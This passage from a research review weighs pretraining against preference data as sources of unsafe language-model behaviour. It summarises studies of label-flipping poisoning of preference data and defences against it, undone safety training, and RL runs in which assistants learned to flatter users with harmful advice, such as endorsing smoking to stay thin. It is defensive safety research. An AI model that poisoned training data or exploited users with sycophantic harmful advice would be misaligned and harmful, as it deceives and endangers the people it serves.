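They study a much simpler model than a language model. It describes each answer with a fixed list of numbers and learns only how much weight to give each number. Let d be the chosen answer's list minus the rejected answer's, and let σ(z) be the probability that the model currently gives to the recorded preference. The pair's gradient, which determines the next update, is

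−β(1 − σ(z))d with the correct label

βσ(z)d with the label swapped

The difference between the two gradients is always βd. For example, if β is 1 and σ(z) is 0.8, the gradients are −0.2d and 0.8d. The possible damage therefore depends only on how different the two answers are, so a developer can calculate it before training without knowing which labels are wrong.

The defender first estimates K, the largest number of labels that an attacker could have swapped. *Trim-K* deletes the K pairs with the greatest possible damage. *Soft-Trim-K* keeps them but gives them less weight:

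weight = exp(−(K + 1 − rank)/τ)

Rank 1 is the most dangerous pair, and τ controls how much the method lowers the weights of the top K pairs. The researchers used K = 48,000 and τ = 20,000, so the top pair had a weight of about 0.09 and the pair halfway down had 0.30. Pairs ranked below 48,000th kept their full weight.

The methods were tested on 160,000 preference pairs, with 30% of the labels swapped. Each resulting model was scored by its Kullback–Leibler divergence from a model trained on the clean labels, where 0 means the two models behave the same.

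| Attack | Training method | Divergence from the clean model |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the most influential pairs | DPO | 0.155 |
| Same | Soft-Trim-K | 0.064 |
| Same | Trim-K | 0.018 |
| Push the model towards a chosen target | DPO with a penalty for large changes | 0.130 |
| Same | Soft-Trim-K with the same penalty | 0.123 |
| Same | Trim-K with the same penalty | 0.118 |

The first attack is the best case for Trim-K because the attacker swaps the same pairs that the defence deletes. Trimming reduced the divergence by only 9% under the second attack, which is more realistic.

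Trimming also discards correct data. If 30% of labels are wrong at random, deleting 48,000 pairs removes about 33,600 correct ones and leaves about 30% of the remaining labels wrong. In further tests on three datasets, both methods with the penalty beat ordinary DPO when the attacker could swap 20% to 30% of the labels. With smaller attacks, the lost data and the penalty could do more harm than the swapped labels. If the defender sets K too low, the mathematical guarantee no longer applies.

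The main results don't measure safety. A model can be close on average to one trained on clean data and still comply with one kind of harmful request. The mathematics also depends on the simple model, and Yang and colleagues report only preliminary experiments with more complex ones.

### Finding the pairs that teach safety

In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) looked for pairs that matter specifically for safety. They trained reward models on about 102,000 safety pairs, then used a sparse autoencoder to split the models' internal activity into 16,384 features. They ranked the features by how much they differed between chosen and rejected answers, had GPT-4o rate the top ones for relevance to safety, and kept 32. A pair scores high if the chosen answer has more of the safe features, or fewer of the unsafe ones, than the rejected answer.

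To simulate an attack, the researchers swapped the labels on the highest-scoring pairs and trained new reward models. The table gives the models' safety scores out of 100 on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models.

| Labels swapped | 1 billion parameters, targeted | 1 billion, random | 3 billion parameters, targeted | 3 billion, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.3 | 92.3 | 94.9 | 94.9 |
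| 0.5% | 83.1 | 93.2 | 86.9 | 94.7 |
| 1% | 79.7 | 91.9 | 84.2 | 94.5 |
| 5% | 71.8 | 92.8 | 75.1 | 93.9 |

About 500 targeted wrong labels did far more damage than 5,000 random ones. This supports the earlier prediction that wrong labels do the most harm when they cluster on one kind of request. Scores for ordinary chat stayed about the same in the targeted attacks, so a developer who checked only general quality would have missed the problem. A robustness test that swaps labels at random can greatly underestimate the damage a deliberate attacker could do.

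The researchers also cleaned the original data by removing the lowest-scoring pairs. Removing 4% worked best, raising the safety score from 92.3 to 94.2 for the smaller model and from 94.9 to 96.5 for the larger one. Removing more gave smaller gains, possibly because it also deleted unusual but useful examples. Chat scores rose slightly.

Chance may explain part of these improvements because they are small. Swapping 0.5% of labels at random should have slightly harmed the smaller model, but it appeared to improve it by 0.9 points. Shi and colleagues didn't use the reward models to train an assistant, so the effect on actual answers is unknown. They also cleaned only the original data. After a real attack, the developer would have to find the safety features with a reward model trained on the swapped labels, and that model might have learned to prefer unsafe answers.

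## Comparing pretraining and preference data as sources of unsafe behaviour

Pretraining gives a model its toxic language and dangerous skills, and later training often hides them without removing them. Preference data can make a model comply with requests that it refused at the previous checkpoint. Each can therefore be the main source of some unsafe behaviour. But attributing a percentage of unsafe behaviour to each stage makes little sense, because the effect of harmful data in one stage depends on the other stage, and in one experiment the effect reversed.

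### Toxicity before and after post-training

Base models write more toxic text than assistants do. *PolygloToxicityPrompts* (Jain, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) collected 425,000 passages from web pages in 17 languages and tested 62 models, most now old, on a sample of them. Each model wrote ten continuations per passage. Base models averaged 0.281 on Perspective's toxicity scale, which runs from 0 to 1. Models that had gone through SFT or preference training scored about 0.4 standard deviations lower, with barely any difference between the SFT and preference-trained models. The choice between DPO, IPO and two other preference methods also made little difference.

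This fits the view that toxicity comes from pretraining and that post-training suppresses it, but it is weak evidence about causes because the base models and the assistants were mostly different models with different pretraining data. The task also suits base models, since they learned to continue web pages. The toxicity of their continuations followed that of the passage more closely, with a correlation of 0.65, compared with 0.49 for preference-trained models. The highest scores came from Pythia models, whose pretraining corpus was also one of the two sources of the test passages. A high score before post-training also doesn't show where an assistant's remaining toxicity comes from.

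Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, looked inside a model to find out what DPO does to toxicity. They used the medium-sized version of GPT-2, which is very small by current standards. Each of its 24 layers contains 4,096 pairs of vectors, a *key* and a *value*. The layer compares the incoming activity x with every key and adds up the values in proportion to the match:

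output = f(x · k₁)v₁ + f(x · k₂)v₂ + …

where f is close to zero when x doesn't match the key. The researchers then went through five steps:

1. They trained a probe to recognise toxic comments from the model's internal activity. It was 94% accurate.
2. They searched for value vectors that point in the same direction as the probe. Several of these make swear words and insults more likely.
3. They ran DPO on pairs with an ordinary continuation as the chosen answer and a toxic one as the rejected answer. Average toxicity on 1,199 sentence openings fell from 0.453 to 0.208.
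4. They compared the parameters before and after. The toxic vectors had barely changed, but many small changes elsewhere had shifted the incoming activity away from the toxic keys.
5. They multiplied seven of the toxic keys by ten. Toxicity rose to 0.458, about where it had started, and the model predicted ordinary text as well as before.

DPO had therefore left the mechanisms for producing toxic text in place and trained the model to avoid using them. Lee and colleagues suspect that the penalty for drifting from the reference model encourages such small, scattered changes. The experiment is good evidence that these mechanisms came from pretraining, since DPO started from the pretrained model. But users who only typed prompts couldn't multiply keys by ten, so for them DPO determined how often the model wrote abuse.

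### Whether models drift back towards pretraining

A stronger version of the case for pretraining is that it keeps pulling on the finished model. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, call this *elasticity*. They start from the fact that prediction and compression are equivalent, because a model that gives a text a high probability can also encode it in few bits. They then consider a model that compresses a large pretraining dataset, a much smaller alignment dataset and a still smaller dataset that someone adds later. Their theorem states that the added data makes the model worse at compressing both of the others, and that the damage is inversely proportional to their size:

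|D₁| × Δ₁ ≈ |D₂| × Δ₂

Here |D₁| and |D₂| are the sizes of the pretraining and alignment datasets, and Δ is how far the model moves away from each one. The smaller dataset is like the softer of two springs joined end to end, which stretches further. Tice and colleagues trained models on about 550 billion tokens before post-training and about 4 billion in SFT. By this rule, further fine-tuning should move such a model roughly 140 times as far from its SFT data as from its pretraining data.

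The theorem assumes that the model fits all three datasets together, so the order of training doesn't matter. In real fine-tuning, the model is trained only on the new data. The proof also relies on an assumption about how the data is distributed, which Ji and colleagues list as its main limitation. The evidence for elasticity therefore comes mostly from their experiments.

One experiment used versions of a model saved at several points during SFT. Training a later version on an earlier version's answers gave a lower training loss than the reverse in all 27 comparisons, sometimes by a lot (0.159 against 0.202) and sometimes by almost nothing (0.1719 against 0.1721). Losses on two sets of answers aren't perfectly comparable, because one set may be easier to predict.

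Another experiment trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 safe answers and then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models trained on more safe answers started out safer, but they lost that safety faster and ended up less safe than models trained on fewer. Safety also fell faster at first in larger models and in models with more pretraining. Learning from the unsafe answers doesn't fully explain this surprising result. But the result doesn't establish a pull back towards pretrained behaviour, because the unsafe answers also pushed the models in that direction. A better test would use data that favours neither safe nor pretrained behaviour.

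Tice and colleagues ran a test of this kind by training their finished models further on harmless questions and code. They had cited elasticity as a reason to study pretraining, but misalignment rates barely changed, even in the model whose rate had fallen by about half during post-training.

That result is evidence against a general tendency to return to pretrained behaviour, but the models had already practised multiple-choice questions in midtraining and SFT, so further training on them may have changed little. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) argues that examples are most likely to trigger this return when the desired answer differs most from what the aligned model would predict. Fine-tuning on harmless data has clearly weakened refusals in other experiments, including one by Minder and colleagues in which the models' values held up much better.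 Refusals may be easier to lose than the tendencies that Tice and colleagues measured.

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, explain the loss of safety without giving pretraining a special role. Let S be the probability that the model gives an aligned answer, such as a refusal. In the simplest version of their theory, the change in S after a step of SFT is proportional to

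S(1 − S) × (rebound + drive)

rebound = −S × c₊ + (1 − S) × c₋

The drive is positive if the training data resembles the model's aligned answers more than its other answers, and negative if it resembles them less. The values c₊ and c₋ measure how little the wording of each kind of answer varies. Each equals 1 if the model always uses the same words, and approaches 0 as the wording becomes more varied.

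Suppose a model refuses 95% of harmful requests and c₋ is 0.1. The rebound is about −0.76 if its refusals nearly always use the same words (c₊ = 0.8), but only about −0.19 if they vary more (c₊ = 0.2). When the new data resembles neither kind of answer, the drive is zero and the rebound alone makes the model less safe. A model that has learned to refuse with one stock apology should therefore lose that behaviour more easily than a model with varied refusals. Huang and colleagues found a pattern consistent with this when they varied the diversity of the fine-tuning data.

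In this theory the rebound works in both directions, so further training tends to improve the behaviour of a model that almost always misbehaves. The amount of pretraining data doesn't appear in the formula, although pretraining affects how strongly one example influences another. The theory also predicts that a model whose safety training has worn off will relearn safe behaviour faster than it first learned it. Huang and colleagues observed this faster relearning for refusals, emergent misalignment and the sentiment of a text. A pull towards pretraining wouldn't explain it, because the earlier safety training must have left something behind.

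### Harm that begins in post-training

The OLMo 2 case is the clearest evidence that pretraining isn't the only source of unsafe behaviour. DPO made the model comply with certain harmful requests it had refused after SFT, and swapping the labels on some preference pairs removed most of the harmful answers. Both checkpoints had the same pretraining, so it can't explain the difference between them.

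DPO can teach a model answers that it would rarely or never write, because the answers in the pairs often come from other models. Reinforcement learning on a model's own answers, however, can reinforce harmful advice only if the model sometimes gives it. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, studied how much protection this limit offers. They trained 11 assistants with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters in three settings. In two, simulated users asked for personal advice, and in the third they asked about politics.

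Half the users gave high ratings to answers that told them what they wanted to hear. In one conversation, an aspiring fashion model asks whether to take up smoking to stay thin, and a trained assistant replies enthusiastically that it would be foolish not to try. The other users gave high ratings to sensible answers. The researchers measured how much more harmful the assistants' answers were for the first group than for the second. The assistants could also earn good ratings with safe answers, such as asking the user a question, so they did not need to give harmful advice.

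When the assistant acted as a therapist, larger models were much less likely to exploit these users, with a correlation of −0.84 between size and harm. In the other two settings, the correlation was positive (0.81 and 0.72). Larger models seem to respond better to an explicit reason for caution, such as a therapist's role, but they are also better at detecting from a user's writing style that flattery will work.

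To separate the effect of safety training from that of model size, Eshuijs and colleagues gave two 7-billion-parameter base models the same training in the therapist setting. Both became about as harmful as the smallest assistants, whereas assistants of the same size showed little or no harmful behaviour, so the protection came from post-training. In this experiment, the reward strengthened bad advice that the base models already gave. In the assistants, earlier safety training had made such advice too rare to be reinforced.

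A model that rarely gives harmful advice produces few harmful answers to learn from. Each run used 600 prompts with five answers each, and about 1,500 of those 3,000 answers went to users who might reward harmful advice. A model that gives such advice one time in ten would produce about 150 harmful answers for these users, while one that gives it one time in 10,000 would probably produce none.

However, a model that shows no problem at the start can still become harmful later. Three Qwen models showed no difference between the two groups of users at first, but the one with 4 billion parameters later became more harmful than the two smallest. Most of the seven standard safety benchmarks the researchers checked also failed to predict which models would become harmful. The researchers suggest that SFT and methods that train on other models' answers lack this protection. That would fit the OLMo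 2 case, where the DPO pairs came from 20 different models.

### A harmful history behind identical refusals

Two models can refuse equally well and still differ in how easily they become harmful again. Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *DANGERLENS*, tested this with Qwen 1.5 base models of three sizes. They gave one copy of each model safety training on 1,000 examples. They trained another copy on 1,000 harmful answers first, then gave it the same safety training. Both copies now complied with fewer than 1% of the 320 harmful requests in a standard test. The researchers then trained both on harmful answers and measured the attack success rate as they went along:

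| Harmful examples after safety training | 0.5 billion, safety only | 0.5 billion, harmful first | 4 billion, safety only | 4 billion, harmful first | 7 billion, safety only | 7 billion, harmful first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 200 | 18.5% | 25.4% | 32.9% | 44.8% | 43.3% | 47.3% |
| 400 | 27.0% | 31.6% | 36.1% | 45.9% | 43.6% | 47.2% |
| 800 | 22.9% | 30.1% | 43.6% | 43.4% | 49.5% | 54.4% |
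| 1,000 | 26.7% | 29.6% | 40.7% | 41.0% | 45.8% | 51.5% |

The copies with a harmful history relapsed faster. The difference was clearest for the 4-billion-parameter model after 200 examples, but it had disappeared by 800. For the largest model, the gap after 200 examples was smaller than the usual variation between its three training runs. In all copies, 200 harmful examples did far more damage than the difference in history.

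Yang, Yan and colleagues also looked for traces of the harmful training before the relapse. Their method translates the activity in the model's middle layers into a list of the 20 most likely words, then counts those that name a harmful goal or a means to it. For instance, one model had "phishing" on its list while refusing a request, and the word appeared in its answer after the relapse. Copies with a harmful history had more such words on average, but the largest average difference was only about 0.1 words per list. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the copies with a harmful history had fewer such words on average in two of the eight categories of harm.

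This is only indirect evidence about pretraining, because the earlier exposure was a round of fine-tuning on harmful answers, whereas a base model is trained on harmful text scattered among billions of other documents. The later harmful examples also seem to come from the same set of 1,000 as the first, so the exposed copy may have been relearning answers it had already been trained on. That copy had also received more training overall, which could account for part of the gap.

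This result may be compatible with the finding by Li, Chen and colleagues that early toxic text makes detoxification work better. They measured how well a model responds to safety training, whereas Yang, Yan and colleagues measured how well the effects of safety training survive later harmful training. A model that represents harm clearly might be both easier to correct and easier to corrupt. Nobody has measured both properties in the same models.

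### Why percentage shares mislead

The experiment by Li, Chen and colleagues also shows what goes wrong when someone tries to divide responsibility between stages. These are their ToxiGen scores with and without 4chan text in pretraining, and with and without DPO (lower is better):

| | Clean pretraining text | 10% 4chan text | Effect of the 4chan text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without DPO | 41.40 | 49.50 | +8.10 |
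| With DPO | 38.86 | 27.45 | −11.41 |
| Effect of DPO | −2.54 | −22.05 | |

Training on 4chan text made the model more toxic before DPO but less toxic after it, because DPO reduced toxicity almost nine times as much in that model as in the one trained without 4chan text.

Suppose someone wants to explain the whole difference between the clean model without DPO and the 4chan model with DPO, a fall of 13.95 points. One way is to add the 4chan text first and then DPO. Another is to add DPO first and then the 4chan text. This order is only a matter of bookkeeping, since pretraining always comes first in practice. But it changes the answer completely:

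| Order of the calculation | Due to the 4chan text | Due to DPO | Share of the fall due to the 4chan text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4chan text, then DPO | +8.10 | −22.05 | −58% |
| DPO, then 4chan text | −11.41 | −2.54 | 82% |
| Average of both orders | −1.655 | −12.295 | 12% |

All three rows add up to the same total, and the data give no reason to prefer one. The average, known in game theory as the *Shapley value*, gives both orders equal weight, but it doesn't show the most important fact, which is that adding 4chan text without DPO makes the model worse. A developer who read that 4chan text accounts for 12% of the improvement might add some to a model that will never go through DPO.

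Assigning each stage a share of the change makes sense only if its effect does not depend on the other stage. The *interaction*, which is the effect of the 4chan text with DPO minus its effect without DPO, tests this. It would be zero if the stages were independent. Here it is −11.41 − 8.10 = −19.51, which is larger in magnitude than the whole change being divided. Scores on RealToxicityPrompts show the same pattern, since the 4chan text raised toxicity by 14.93 points without DPO and lowered it by 16.65 points with DPO.

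It isn't clear from the paper whether DPO started from the base models or from models that had already gone through SFT. If it started from the SFT models, the DPO scores should be compared with the SFT scores, which were 39.27 for the clean model and 37.62 for the 4chan model. The 4chan text would then reduce toxicity by 1.65 points before DPO and by 11.41 points after it. The size of the effect would still depend heavily on DPO, but the change of direction would be due to post-training as a whole rather than DPO alone.

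### An experiment that varies both sources

A proper comparison would vary the harmful content of the pretraining corpus and of the preference data independently. The simplest design has four finished models:

| | Corrected preference labels | Original preference labels |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered pretraining corpus | A | B |
| Original pretraining corpus | C | D |

If the letters stand for each model's rate of unsafe behaviour, a developer who has model D would lower the rate by D − B by filtering the corpus, by D − C by correcting the labels, and by D − A by doing both. The interaction is D − B − C + A. If it is close to zero, the benefits of the two repairs roughly add up, and it makes sense to call the data whose repair lowers the rate more the main source. If it is large, the benefit of each repair depends on whether the developer also makes the other.

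Several details would affect whether the answer is useful:

- All four models need the same SFT data. Otherwise, SFT could account for the difference. A larger version could vary the harmful content of the SFT data too, which would require eight models.
- The filtered corpus should be as large as the original. Tice and colleagues achieved this by replacing the documents they removed with further copies of those they kept.
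- The researchers should measure toxicity, harmful compliance, hazardous knowledge and broad misalignment separately, because a repair can change one without the others.
- They should repeat the tests after further fine-tuning, both harmless and harmful, because models with the same refusal rate can have different weaknesses.

It is harder to decide how much contamination each source should contain. There is no natural way to equate a billion tokens of abusive web pages with 10,000 mislabelled preference pairs, and whichever source is more heavily contaminated may look like the main source of unsafe behaviour. Using real datasets and cleaning each with the best available method would avoid an arbitrary choice. The result would apply only to those datasets and cleaning methods, but that is probably what a developer wants to know.

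None of the studies compared above included this experiment. Li, Chen and colleagues varied the pretraining text but kept the preference data the same, as did Tice and colleagues. The OLMo 2 researchers varied only the preference data.

Compute is a smaller obstacle than it may seem. Tice and colleagues needed 20,000 GPU hours for each base model, so two corpora with three runs each would take about 120,000 hours. Researchers could then train each base model with DPO separately on each set of labels, which takes much less compute than pretraining. For broad misalignment, they could skip pretraining, because Tice and colleagues have released their models. They would need to write preference pairs about deception and power-seeking, swap the labels in one copy of the data, and train each of the four released base models separately on each version.
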